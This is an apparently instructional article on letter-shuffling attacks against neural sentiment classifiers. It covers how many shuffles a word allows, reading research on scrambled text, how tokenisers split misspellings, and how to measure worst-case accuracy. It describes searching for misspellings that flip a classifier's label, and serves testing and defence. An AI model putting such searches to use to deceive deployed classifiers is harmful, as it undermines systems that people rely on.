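# Letter-shuffling attacks on neural sentiment classifiers: how they work, how to measure them and how to defend against them

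## Letter shuffling, sentiment classifiers and what people can still read

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the opinion in a text, usually as "positive" or "negative". Shops use classifiers on product reviews, and researchers often use them on film reviews, which are plentiful and mostly easy for people to label. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A developer trains the network on thousands of texts that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Given a new text, the network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the higher score. Nothing in this procedure makes the network treat a misspelled word as the word the writer meant. In a letter-shuffling attack, someone exploits this by reordering the letters of a word or two, which changes the label even though people can read the review much as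 before.

Much of the research on such attacks uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a 2013 collection of single sentences from film reviews. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, count 8,544 sentences, with a vocabulary of more than 16,000 words. The collection is a treebank because it breaks each sentence into nested phrases, each with its own sentiment label, from very negative to very positive. The two-class form, SST-2, keeps only positive and negative examples and is one of the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

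Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on whole sentences only. It labelled 90.3% of unaltered reviews correctly, a share called the clean accuracy. The GLUE figure for BERT is slightly higher, which they attribute to the extra examples that training on phrases supplies. To measure the damage from misspellings, a tester should therefore calculate the drop from the tested model's own clean accuracy, not from a published SST-2 score.

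Their paper gives a nine-word review as an example: "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The classifier correctly labels it positive. Swapping the *a* and the first *u* in "beautiful" to make "beuatiful" turns the label negative, and so does dropping the *o* from "downbeat". A person could skip "beuatiful" entirely and still judge the review from "a triumph".

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, define adversarial attacks as changes that preserve the true label and fool machines but not people. To count as an attack, a misspelling must therefore meet two conditions. First, the classifier must label the original text correctly and the altered text wrongly. Second, readers must still give the altered text its original label. Replacing "beautiful" with "dreadful" would fail the second condition because readers would change the label too. A shuffle so thorough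 that no reader can recognise the word also fails it. A program can check the first condition thousands of times an hour, but checking the second takes people, and researchers tend to assume it holds.

### Counting the shuffles

Three kinds of edit matter here. An *adjacent swap* exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word without moving the first or last letter, as in "beuatiful". An *inner shuffle* randomly reorders all the letters between the first and last, which might give "bfuitaeul". A *first-letter shuffle* keeps only the first letter in place and randomly reorders the rest, which might give "blufituae". Every adjacent swap is also a possible inner shuffle, and every inner shuffle is a possible first-letter shuffle.

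The numbers grow quickly. "Beautiful" has nine letters, and a first-letter shuffle can move eight of them. Eight different letters would have 8! = 40,320 orders, but the word contains two *u*'s, and exchanging those changes nothing, so the count halves. One of the remaining orders is the correct spelling, which leaves

8!/2! − 1 = 20,160 − 1 = 20,159 misspellings.

An inner shuffle moves seven letters, again with both *u*'s among them:

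7!/2! − 1 = 2,520 − 1 = 2,519 misspellings.

The seven inner letters of "beautiful" form six neighbouring pairs, none with two identical letters, so there are six adjacent swaps. A word has k!/(m₁! m₂! …) − 1 shuffles, where k is the number of movable letters and each m is the number of times a repeated letter occurs among them. If an attacker may alter several words at once, the options for each word multiply together.

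Only 2,519 of the 20,159 first-letter shuffles of "beautiful" keep the *l* at the end. Inner shuffles fix both the first and last letters, so evidence about them covers about an eighth of what the first-letter rule permits for this word.

That matters because most published experiments use a related rule instead. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested adjacent swaps, inner shuffles and completely random orders in which even the first letter moves. Eger and Benz tested the last two. The first-letter shuffle lies between those two, so readers need to check which letters stayed in place in each experiment.

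### What moving letters costs a reader

The belief that people can read shuffled words has a scholarly source in Rawlinson's (1976) doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*. The thesis describes about sixteen experiments in which adults and children read text with rearranged or replaced letters. Some conditions kept one letter at each end of the word and randomised the rest, and others kept two at each end. One kept the first two letters and randomised everything after them, including the last letter, which is close to a shuffle that keeps only the first letter. Rawlinson's own summary of the thesis includes no reading scores, but it concludes that readers identify middle letters largely regardless of position, and that larger units seem to matter only at the beginnings and ends of words.

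In September 2003 a scrambled paragraph spread across the internet, with a claim that research at "Cambridge University" had shown that only the first and last letters of a word need to be in the right place. Nobody at Cambridge had done such research. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which studies reading in Cambridge, later traced the idea to Rawlinson. In a 1999 letter to *New Scientist*, he had written that randomising the letters in the middle of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader noticed only four or five errors on a full page.

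The unit's web page on the affair shows how much easier the famous paragraph is to read than it might have been. In the sentence claiming that the rest of the word "can be a total mess", eight of the fifteen words are intact, because shuffling inner letters cannot change words of three letters or fewer. These are mostly grammatical words, which show how the sentence is structured. Many of the other words have only neighbouring letters exchanged ("porbelm"). None of the scrambles spells a different word, most roughly keep the sound of the original, and the context makes the next word easy to guess.

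Without that help, the same rule produces text that is much harder to read. The page applies it to a news headline and turns "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr". A later version, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, turns "Cambridge University" into "Cragdimbe Utinsivery", keeping the first and last letters of each word in place. A tester can't tell from the rule's name whether an inner shuffle will be almost invisible or close to illegible.

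In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much shuffled letters hinder reading. Thirty students at Durham University read eighty sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in every content word of more than four letters, about 40% of all words. The swapped letters were inside the word, at its end or at its beginning.

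| Place of the exchange | "problem" becomes | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | problem | 255 | – |
| inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| end of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

(Rayner and colleagues print 12% for the inner exchange, but the speeds they report work out at 11%, the figure the Cambridge unit also quotes.) The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, though half of them said there were a few words they did not understand. Rayner and colleagues consider the losses underestimates, since more than half of the words in each sentence were intact. They also report from related work that replacing letters does far more harm than moving them, and at least doubles reading time. A shuffle is therefore a fairly mild edit for its size. Related work also found that swapping letters across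 the boundary between two parts of a word makes it harder to read than swapping them within one part, so "susnhine" is harder than "sunhsine". If that carries over to suffixes, the hardest of the six adjacent swaps of "beautiful" should be "beautfiul", where the *f* of "-ful" has moved into the stem.

Other experiments also suggest that letters at the edges of a word matter more than those in the middle. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex can explain jumbled word reading*, showed sixteen people strings of letters and asked whether each was a word. People were slower to reject a string when the swapped letters came from the middle of a word rather than an edge, which suggests that a middle swap leaves the string looking more like the original. They were also slower to reject a light scramble such as PENICL, from "pencil", than a heavy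 one such as VTAOCE, from "octave". The first letter seems to matter most. *The First Shall Be First* (2025) discusses two patients with attentional dyslexia, a reading disorder that involves impaired attention. The patients mistook many scrambled words for real ones, but they rejected words with a displaced first letter, such as RCANE for "crane", as often as unrelated nonsense.

So there is good reason to keep the first letter fixed, but the case for letting the last one move is much weaker. In Rayner's experiment, swapping letters at the end of a word slowed reading more than twice as much as swapping letters inside it, even though the last letter moved only one place. A shuffle that fixes only the first letter can move the last letter to any position after the first.

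Moving letters farther also makes text harder to read. Chandra, Krügel and Engbert (2020), in *Modulation of oculomotor control during reading of mirrored and inverted texts*, had people read a German story under several distortions, including the inner shuffle. They divided 37 readers among four kinds of altered text, so each group was small. On shuffled words of five to seven letters, the estimated probability that a reader's eyes would fixate the same word again was 0.65, compared with 0.16 for normal text. Practice did not help much. Readers took in 84% of normal words with a single fixation, compared with 74% of shuffled words in the first session and 73% in the last, after several half-hours of training at home.

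A first-letter shuffle can move letters a long way and can also move the last letter, and neither set of figures measures the two effects together. Adding the figures up would be guesswork. The shuffle probably reduces reading speed by more than the 26% found for a single exchange at the end of a word, at least when it alters as many words as Rayner's exchanges did.

People who read scrambled text more slowly may still understand it. Belinkov and Bisk write that there appears to be no evidence that the first and last letters must stay in place for comprehension. They also gave a scrambled German version of the Cambridge text to a native speaker who had never seen it, and the speaker translated it without trouble. This is weak evidence that people can still read text when these letters move, because the test involved only one person and a text that mostly kept its first and last letters in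 place.

Much of the Cambridge paragraph's legibility comes from short words that an inner shuffle leaves unchanged. A first-letter shuffle can alter any word of three or more letters if its movable letters differ, so "the" becomes "teh", "and" becomes "adn" and "can" becomes "cna". When it is applied to every word it can change, the sentence with eight of its fifteen words intact has three left.

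### Checking that the verdict survives

Researchers who use shuffles often rely on earlier studies to claim that people can still read the shuffled text. In *Mischief*, de Wynter (2020) shuffles the inner letters of words of more than three letters and calls the results human-readable, citing Rawlinson's thesis and later reading research but not testing any readers. Eger and Benz dismiss shuffles that can also move the first letter as unrealistic because they assume, perhaps rightly, that these would defeat human readers too.

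Pruthi and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of 50 reviews that a classifier had mislabelled after an attack altered them, along with 50 untouched reviews. People's judgments matched the original label for 48 of the attacked reviews and 49 of the untouched ones. Since people sometimes disagree with the label even when nothing is wrong with the spelling, the relevant figure is the difference between the two groups, which was one review.

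The check was small, though. With only 50 reviews, the true rate could be anywhere between about 87% and 99%, and the paper does not describe the people who judged them. More important for shuffling, the attacker could change only one or two characters in a review, by swapping letters, dropping one, adding one or replacing one with a neighbouring key. It could not change the first or last letter of any word, words under four letters or stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The 48 out of 50 is therefore good evidence that people still read a review as positive when it contains "beuatiful", but the check did not test heavier shuffles such as "blufituae".

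The same check for first-letter shuffles would need the same two groups, attacked and untouched, and the attacked reviews should again be ones that fooled the classifier. A random sample of shuffles could be easier to read, because a search that tries thousands of letter orders and keeps whichever flips the label may well favour the orders that scramble the word most, and those are the least readable. Adding a third group, of shuffled reviews that did not fool the classifier, would show whether the search favours less readable orders.

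Each judge should see only one version of a review, because anybody who has read the clean sentence will recognise the shuffled one. The judge first chooses between positive, negative and "cannot tell". Without the third option, judges who cannot tell will guess, and half of all blind guesses between two labels are right. The judge then types the word that the misspelling stands for. In the running example, a judge who cannot read "blufituae" may still call the review positive because of "triumph", in which case a changed label is the classifier's mistake. In "a blufituae film", no other word shows the sentiment, so if the judge cannot read "blufituae", the review no longer has a clear sentiment and a changed label is not a mistake.

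Reading time also needs some control, because with a minute to spare, many people could solve "blufituae" as an anagram, which is a different activity from reading a review. A tester can limit the time per review, or record it and report it with the verdicts. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, an eye-movement study of young and older adults, had participants go back over the sentences after the reading task and circle the nonwords. This step is worth borrowing because it separates misspellings people never noticed from those they noticed but still understood.

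The judges' verdicts can then be used to correct the attack's success rate. If a search flips the classifier's labels on 300 of 1,000 reviews, and judges keep the original verdict on 80% of a sample of those 300, then about 240 of the flips are real attacks. In the other 60 or so, the shuffling kept people from reading the sentiment correctly too. A sample of 200 attacked reviews would be better than one of 50, because an observed rate of 96% would then put the true rate between about 92% and 98%. It also helps to report results separately by whether the last letter moved and by how many words changed, since reading research suggests that both make shuffled text harder to read.

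Short words need particular care. They offer few shuffles, as the counts below show, but some of those few do a great deal.

| Word | First-letter shuffles | Inner shuffles | Adjacent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| never | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| great | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| beautiful | 20,159 | 2,519 | 6 |

If the first letter stays fixed, "not" can only be shuffled to "nto". Most people will recognise it, but a reader who misses it in "nto a good film" will take the review as positive, just as the classifier did. Missing a negation reverses a review's meaning, whereas missing an adjective usually just makes the review vaguer. Pruthi and colleagues avoided the problem by barring edits to stopwords and to words under four letters, so their human check doesn't show whether people can still read negations this short once they are shuffled. A tester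 who allows such edits should have judges assess reviews with altered negations as a separate group, and should decide beforehand whether the apostrophe in "isn't" counts as a letter that can move.

Some shuffles produce real words. If the last letter can move, "never" can become "nerve" and "great" can become "grate". Fixing the last letter in place does not prevent this. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) lists "except" and "expect" among the pairs that an inner shuffle can confuse, and "scared" and "sacred" are another. Such pairs cause one problem for defences that ignore letter order and another for human checks, where the judge sees no misspelling to correct. "A grate film" is an obvious slip, but if a critic was "sacred" by a horror film, the judge has to work out whether that was a typing error or a joke. The simplest solution is to check every shuffled word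 against a dictionary, leave the matches out of the main count and report how many there were.

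## What a shuffled word becomes inside the model

A classifier must turn words into numbers before it can label a text, and most models do this with a lookup table. A program called a tokeniser divides the text into tokens and finds each one in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Each entry has its own row of numbers, called an embedding, which is adjusted during training. The network receives only these rows, not the spelling. If "beautiful" and "beuatiful" were both entries, they would be as separate in the table as "beautiful" and "Tuesday", and their embeddings would be similar only if the training text used the two in similar ways. The effect of a shuffle therefore depends on the size of the tokens, which ranges from whole words to single bytes across models.

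### Whole words and single letters

A *word-level model* has a vocabulary of whole words. "Beuatiful" will normally be missing from it, so the tokeniser substitutes a catch-all symbol, the *unknown token* or UNK. The network receives "A triumph, relentless and UNK in its downbeat darkness". This removes the adjective completely, but the attacker has little control over the effect, because all 20,159 shuffles of "beautiful" that keep the first letter in place produce the same input. "Blufituae" therefore does no more harm than "beuatiful", though people find it far harder to read.

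The exceptions are shuffles that happen to spell another word. "Grate" has an embedding of its own, and a word-level model will process "a grate film" as if the critic had meant it. A familiar token can do damage too. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenisers, then changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. Six of the fourteen got the answer wrong, although both words have tokens of their own. (That edit replaces a letter, but "great" and "grate" pose the same problem.)

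Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, made BERT work like a word-level model by giving it a tokeniser that splits text only at spaces, so every misspelling became UNK. BERT then scored how similar pairs of sentences were. With 10% of characters replaced by neighbouring keys, its scores had a correlation with human judgments of 0.65 using its normal tokeniser and 0.41 using the space-only one. But the space-only tokeniser had already cut the correlation on clean text from 0.89 to 0.69, because nobody had retrained BERT to work with it. The experiment therefore shows the risk of replacing a trained model's tokeniser, but is weak evidence about models built for whole words from the start.

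A *character-aware model* builds its representation of a word wholly or partly from the letters. In the character-only classifier that Pruthi and colleagues tested, a small network reads each word letter by letter in both directions and condenses it into one vector, a list of numbers representing the word. "Beuatiful" reaches this network with seven of its nine letters in their original places, and "blufituae" with only the *b*. No letter is lost, so the network could in principle produce nearly the same vector as for the correct spelling, but nothing in ordinary training on clean text makes it do so. Each shuffle is also a new input, so an attacker has thousands of variants to try, which helps explain why character-level models can do worse than word-level ones against edits an attacker chooses. Pruthi and colleagues' mixed model joins a letter-based vector to a whole-word vector. In that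 model, "beuatiful" changes the letter-based vector and replaces the whole-word vector with the one for UNK.

### How a subword tokeniser cuts a word

Most current models use a *subword tokeniser*, which keeps frequent words whole and cuts the rest into frequent pieces. BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, takes the longest string in its vocabulary that begins the word, then does the same with whatever remains until it reaches the end. It marks every piece after the first with "##".

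Kumar and colleagues print the output of the standard lower-case BERT tokeniser for a film review that contains both "beautiful" and "nature". Each is a single token when spelled correctly. They then misspell "nature" as "natuee", and the cut goes like this:

1. "Natuee", "natue" and "natu" are not in the vocabulary. "Nat" is, so it becomes the first piece.
2. Of the remaining "uee", the longest continuation in the vocabulary is "##ue".
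3. The last letter becomes "##e".

One wrong letter near the end has replaced the token for "nature" with three others. Similarly, the tokeniser can't return "beautiful" for "beuatiful", or any piece that begins "bea", because the third letter is now a *u*. Each later piece then has to start where the previous one ends.

This makes early letters especially important, and a first-letter shuffle rarely leaves them all in place. Only 119 of the 20,159 first-letter shuffles of "beautiful" (about 0.6%) still begin with "beau", compared with three of the six adjacent swaps. Edits near the end of a word can leave most of the split intact. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) show that BERT's tokeniser splits "robustnesss", with its extra *s*, into "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which only adds a piece to the normal split. By contrast, "inspird", from "inspire", becomes "ins", "##pi"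 and "##rd". They suggest this is why added letters did less harm in their tests than other typos.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which most large language models use, builds its vocabulary from single characters or bytes. A program finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The tokeniser then splits each new word into characters or bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

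Suppose the list of merges is just d+o, c+t, o+r, r+o, do+ct and doct+or. The tokeniser turns the six letters of "doctor" into "do", "ct" and "or", then into "doct" and "or", and finally into the single token "doctor". In "doctro", the merge of *o* and *r* does not apply because the last two letters are reversed. The tokeniser forms "ro" instead, and since no merge joins "doct" to "ro", it stops at two pieces. GPT-2's real tokeniser has a far longer list of merges but produces the same two pieces.

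BPE implementations also differ. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that TikToken, OpenAI's widely used BPE program, stores tokens without recording which two parts formed each one, so it may form a token through merges that standard BPE forbids. A tester should run the program that the classifier uses, because another with the same vocabulary may split a misspelling differently.

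### The vocabulary is a list of frequent strings

Neither method uses any information about words beyond how often strings occur. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, a tokeniser built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built from edited prose. This matters for short words, where a first-letter shuffle often produces a common typo.

Sperduti and Moreo took this much further. They built three WordPiece tokenisers from English Wikipedia, each with BERT's usual 30,522 entries. The first used normal text. For the second they put the inner letters of each word of four or more letters into alphabetical order, and for the third they sorted all the letters. They then gave each tokeniser the same fourteen-word sentence, in the form that it was built for:

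| Word | Built from normal text | Built from text with inner letters sorted | Built from text with all letters sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | because | bacesue | abceesu |
| little | little | liltte | eilltt |
| remember | rem, ##ember | rbee, ##em, ##mr | beee, ##mmr, ##r |
| trust | trust | t, ##rsut | r, ##sttu |
| whole sentence | 16 tokens | 19 tokens | 21 tokens |

The last two columns show that "bacesue" can be as good a token as "because" if the text contains it often enough. They don't show how a normal tokeniser handles a shuffled word, and none of this is standard BERT output. As Sperduti and Moreo note, a model trained on normal text may treat a scrambled "person" as an arbitrary new token with no visible connection to "person".

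The first column also counts against a common explanation of why misspellings cause errors. Kumar and colleagues argue that "natuee" misleads BERT because "nat" is a word with a different meaning. But the normal tokeniser splits even the correctly spelled "remember" into "rem" and "##ember", and "ember" is an unrelated word. A model can learn what that pair means because the pair appears constantly in its training data, where "nat", "##ue" and "##e" will hardly ever have appeared in a row. The unfamiliar sequence therefore seems a better explanation for the errors than the misleading meaning of a single piece.

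*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on inputs in which the tokeniser leaves every word whole than on inputs with split words, such as "bury" cut into "b" and "ury". But split words also tend to be rarer, which could account for some of the difference. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tests the effect of splitting more directly by keeping the spelling correct and forcing the tokeniser to divide the text into single characters. The language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about 3% on two sets of Chinese tasks. So a large model can often cope with an unfamiliar split when the characters are correct and in order. A shuffle also changes the order, so joining the pieces back together doesn't give the original word.

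Large models still recover scrambled words to some extent. *Word Form Matters* (2025) compares the representation of an intact word with that of the last piece of its scrambled form, layer by layer, and finds that the match gradually worsens as the scrambling gets heavier. A word-level model, by contrast, receives the same UNK for a light scramble as for a heavy one.

### Counting the changed tokens

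*Token-edit distance* puts a number on the change. It is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the misspelled one. Dividing by the length of the clean sequence makes texts of different lengths comparable. Altıntaş and colleagues print several tokenisers' cuts of "doctor" and "doctro", which are enough to work out the distance by hand. ("Doctro" is a first-letter shuffle, but not an inner shuffle, since its last letter has moved.)

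| Tokeniser | Method | "doctor" | "doctro" | Token edits | Edits per clean token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (multilingual BERT) | WordPiece | doctor | doc, ##tro | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | doctor | doct, ro | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | doctor | doct, ro | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | doctor | do, ct, ro | 3 | 3 |
| Comma | BPE | do, ctor | doc, tro | 2 | 1 |
| ByT5 | single bytes | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 2 | 0.33 |

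When a word starts as one token, the edit distance equals the number of pieces it breaks into. Shuffling "beautiful" can therefore add at most nine edits, one for each letter.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this distance for five tokenisers. At a noise rate of 10%, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. The gap was wider over whole texts, with 0.66 to 0.86 edits per clean token for character noise and 0.09 to 0.11 for deleted words. Part of that wider gap arises because the 10% rate applies to characters in one case and words in the other. If every character has a one-in-ten chance of replacement, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of having at least one letter replaced, whereas deletion removes one word in ten.

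Fewer changed tokens don't necessarily mean less damage. Tao and colleagues also found that, at the same token-edit distance, a word edit shifted the model's representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit did. This is presumably because "doct" and "ro" preserve some trace of "doctor", while a deleted word leaves none. If the shift grows roughly in line with the number of changed tokens, the extra tokens changed by a misspelling nearly offset its smaller shift per token, and misspelling a word disturbs the representation about as much as deleting it. This rough calculation from averages suggests thinking of a shuffled adjective in a subword model as nearly missing.

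These distances come from randomly replaced characters. Tao and colleagues also tested adjacent swaps, but they used them to measure how much models differ in their response to noise. Sentence-embedding models differed more under swaps than under any other noise they tried. Shuffling a single long word also concentrates the changes more than scattered replacements do. In another test, they kept the share of corrupted characters constant but grouped them into longer runs. The distance fell from 0.73 edits per token for single characters to 0.36 for runs of twelve, because longer runs touch fewer words. Moving ten letters within one word should therefore change fewer tokens than moving ten letters spread across ten words.

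### Models that read characters or bytes

Some transformers, the type of network BERT is, don't use subwords. CANINE reads one character per token, and ByT5 reads one byte per token, which is the same thing for English letters. Shuffling a word's letters therefore changes the order of its tokens but not the tokens themselves. For example, "beuatiful" becomes the same nine tokens as "beautiful", with the first "u" and the "a" swapped.

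Tao and colleagues tested whether this makes a model more robust. They trained CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) in the same way to give sentences with related meanings similar vectors, then scored them on how well they judged sentence similarity. With 10% of characters replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to damaged spelling.

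CANINE's advantage is sizeable, but the tokeniser may not explain all of it, because CANINE had been trained differently from the other models before the experiment. The task wasn't sentiment classification, and the noise replaced letters, whereas shuffling only moves them. CANINE still lost 30% of its score, and a model that reads letters one at a time can still be sensitive to their order.

*TokSuite* offers a cleaner comparison because its fourteen models share their architecture, starting values and order of training documents. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the model with ByT5's tokeniser lost 17% of its clean accuracy on English typos such as "doctro", slightly more than the average of 15%. Across all kinds of English noise, it lost 14%, against an average of 15%. Byte-level reading helped more in other languages. All fourteen models trained on the same number of tokens, and a byte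 holds less than a subword, so the byte model had read much less text than the others. However, four models trained on equal amounts of text showed the same patterns of robustness. The best-controlled evidence therefore shows almost no advantage from byte-level reading on English misspellings.

### Whole-word tokens and rare leftovers

Altıntaş and colleagues also observe that tokenisers which keep complete words as single tokens tend to be affected more by noise. A changed letter makes them split a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of tokens, whereas a tokeniser that already uses small pieces splits the misspelling much as it splits the original. Consistent with this, Comma's tokeniser, the only subword one in the "doctor" table that splits the correct spelling, has the smallest relative change of the five.

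Their own figures only weakly support the idea. They measured the share of words that each tokeniser splits, which is nearly a direct test, and found no significant correlation with performance on their benchmark. Vocabulary size and the average number of tokens per word didn't explain robustness either. mBERT's tokeniser splits only 10% of English words, the lowest share, and the model that uses it lost 11% on English typos, which is better than average. But the same model lost 24% on keyboard errors, the worst result of the fourteen. The English part of the benchmark also has only 1,180 examples spread over 42 kinds of change, or about 28 each, so a gap of two percentage points on one kind of change is less than one example.

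The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, an unusual tokeniser that looks ahead before splitting the text and limits the number of ways it can represent the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues think this consistency may be the reason, but call that speculation. The model also had the lowest clean accuracy of the fourteen, 76% against an average of 84%.

Misspellings can also expose tokens that the model has barely learned. BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary, even when they almost never appear by themselves afterwards. For example, "includ" is a step towards "include" and "including", but is rarely used once those tokens exist. In *LiteToken*, Sun and colleagues find that such leftovers make up about 4% to 10% of the English entries in six tokenisers. For standard BPE, they count a token as a leftover if it remains a separate token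 in less than a quarter of the places where it forms during merging, and if its neighbours are highly predictable. These tokens rarely appear on their own in training text, so their embeddings get little training. "Assembly" is a single token, but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and the rare "sembly", and a swap such as "includnig" could produce "includ" in the same way.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 questions, each with a misspelling or odd punctuation designed to expose a leftover. The language model Qwen-3-8B lost 1.78% of its score. When they removed the leftovers from the tokeniser and let it form other pieces instead, without retraining the model, the loss fell to 0.82%. For the larger Qwen-3-32B, it fell from 0.98% to 0.29%. Removing the leftovers more than halved the losses, but these were already small, even though every edit targeted a leftover. The effect might be larger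 for a short review that depends on one adjective than for a long question, but Sun and colleagues didn't test shuffled sentiment words.

### Inspecting a tokeniser

A tester can learn a good deal about a classifier's exposure to letter-shuffling before running the classifier, using only the tokeniser, a list of reviews and a few minutes of computing.

1. Run the classifier's own tokeniser, with its normal preparation of the text, on whole reviews. Isolated words can mislead, because many tokenisers have different entries for a word with and without a space before it, or with a capital letter.
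2. List the words that carry the sentiment, including negations, and count how many are single tokens when spelled correctly.
3. Generate all the shuffles of each short word and a random sample of perhaps 1,000 for each long one. Keep adjacent swaps, inner shuffles and first-letter shuffles apart.
4. For each shuffle, record the token-edit distance, any UNK and any match with a real word. Record also what *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls token overlap, the share of the distinct clean tokens that survive.
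5. Count the different token sequences that the shuffles of a word produce, and divide by the number of shuffles tried. Pruthi and colleagues call this share *sensitivity*. For "beautiful" it is 1 in 20,159 in a word-level model and 1 in a character-level model.
6. Note which of the resulting tokens are rare in a large sample of ordinary text.

The increase in length is easy to measure with any tokeniser, but it misses most of the change. In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), typos made prompts only 1.08 times as long on average with GPT-2's tokeniser. Splitting "doctor" into two tokens lengthens a twelve-token sentence by about the same proportion, to thirteen tokens, but the model no longer receives the token for "doctor".

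If two shuffles give the same token sequence, an ordinary classifier must give them the same label, so an exhaustive test has to run each different sequence only once. A word-level model may need just one input per word, which makes the worst case quick to find, while a subword or character-level model may need thousands.

The other counts are better for choosing what to test first, such as sentiment words that go from one token to four or turn into UNK or a different real word. But the counts can't be used to rank two models by robustness, as the lack of correlations in *TokSuite* shows, or to measure how much a prediction depends on a given word. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun and colleagues found that one typo in the word with the most influence on BERT's prediction reduced accuracy more than ten typos in the words with the least.

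## Measuring how often shuffling changes the verdict

Inspecting the tokeniser shows which words a shuffle breaks up, but a tester has to run the classifier to learn how often the label changes. The tester can shuffle letters within words at random, which shows how the classifier copes with careless typing, or search for the most harmful shuffle, which shows how it copes with a deliberate attack. The same classifier can pass the random test and fail the search on most reviews, so a figure for "robustness to misspellings" means little without a description of the test that produced it.

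### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the shuffle rule in enough detail for somebody else to repeat it. The term "first-letter shuffle" specifies which letters can move, but not whether "low-budget" is one word or two, or what the program does when a random reordering reproduces the correct spelling. This happens often in short words. An inner shuffle of "film" can only reorder the *i* and the *l*, so it returns "film" half the time. A program that doesn't draw again will leave half of such words intact, so the real rate of shuffling will be lower than the reported one.

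Tran (2026), in *perturber*, argues that small differences like this make robustness figures hard to compare across studies, because each research group writes its own version of the same edit. Tran proposes a shared program with 68 defined text changes. Except for rewrites that need a language model, each change gives the same output for the same text, settings and seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). A tester can get most of the benefit by publishing the shuffling code and the seeds.

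The next decision is which words may be shuffled. Text should be left intact if changing it could change the right answer. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models respond to small changes in their prompts, does not add typos to equations. In a review, the nearest equivalent is a rating written in words, such as "two stars", which becomes "tow stars" when the letters after the first are shuffled.

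The tester also limits how many words may change, usually to one or two in a search and to a share of all words in a random test. A single changed word matters more in a short review. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tried every one-character edit on sentences from SST-2. The sentences that their classifiers still labelled correctly after every edit averaged about 110 characters, and the others averaged 93. Reporting results separately for short and long reviews therefore helps.

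With the rule fixed, the tester shuffles the whole set of reviews several times, using a different random seed each time, and reports the average accuracy and the spread. Extra seeds average out the chance variation from the shuffles but not from the choice of reviews. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 reviews has a margin of about ±2.5 points, however often the tester reshuffles them. Training also involves chance. De Wynter averaged ten seeds in *Mischief* because retraining the same model from a different starting point gave noticeably different scores. A tester comparing types of model should do the same, but one checking a single finished classifier needs only the shuffle seeds.

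Many labels can change with little effect on average accuracy. If shuffling makes 60 correct labels wrong and 20 wrong labels right in 1,000 reviews, 80 labels have changed but accuracy falls by only four points. In an extreme case, Tran replaced words in science questions with ones that people often confuse with them. Each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but about fifty of its answers changed. The tester should compare the labels for each review and count both those that become wrong and those that become right.

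### Worst-case accuracy

A search looks for any allowed misspelling that makes the label wrong. Its result is the *worst-case accuracy*, the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed misspelling:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min 1[f(x′) = yᵢ], where the minimum runs over all x′ in A(xᵢ).

Here N is the number of reviews, yᵢ is the correct label of review xᵢ, and A(xᵢ) is the set containing the review and all its allowed misspellings. The term 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] is 1 if the classifier labels version x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. If the classifier mislabels any version in the set, the minimum is 0 and the review counts as an error.

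Pruthi and colleagues use the same formula but put only the misspellings in the set, so a model can score higher under attack than on clean text. One defended model in their table scores 78.8% on clean text and 78.9% under attack, which could not happen if the set also included the correct spelling.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean reviews correctly, and still labels 640 of those 900 correctly under every shuffle the tester tries. Its measured worst-case accuracy is 640/1,000 = 64%. The *attack success rate* counts only the reviews the classifier got right when clean, so it is (900 − 640)/900 = 28.9%. A report should give both figures and the clean accuracy. A poor classifier can have a low attack success rate simply because it has few correct labels to lose.

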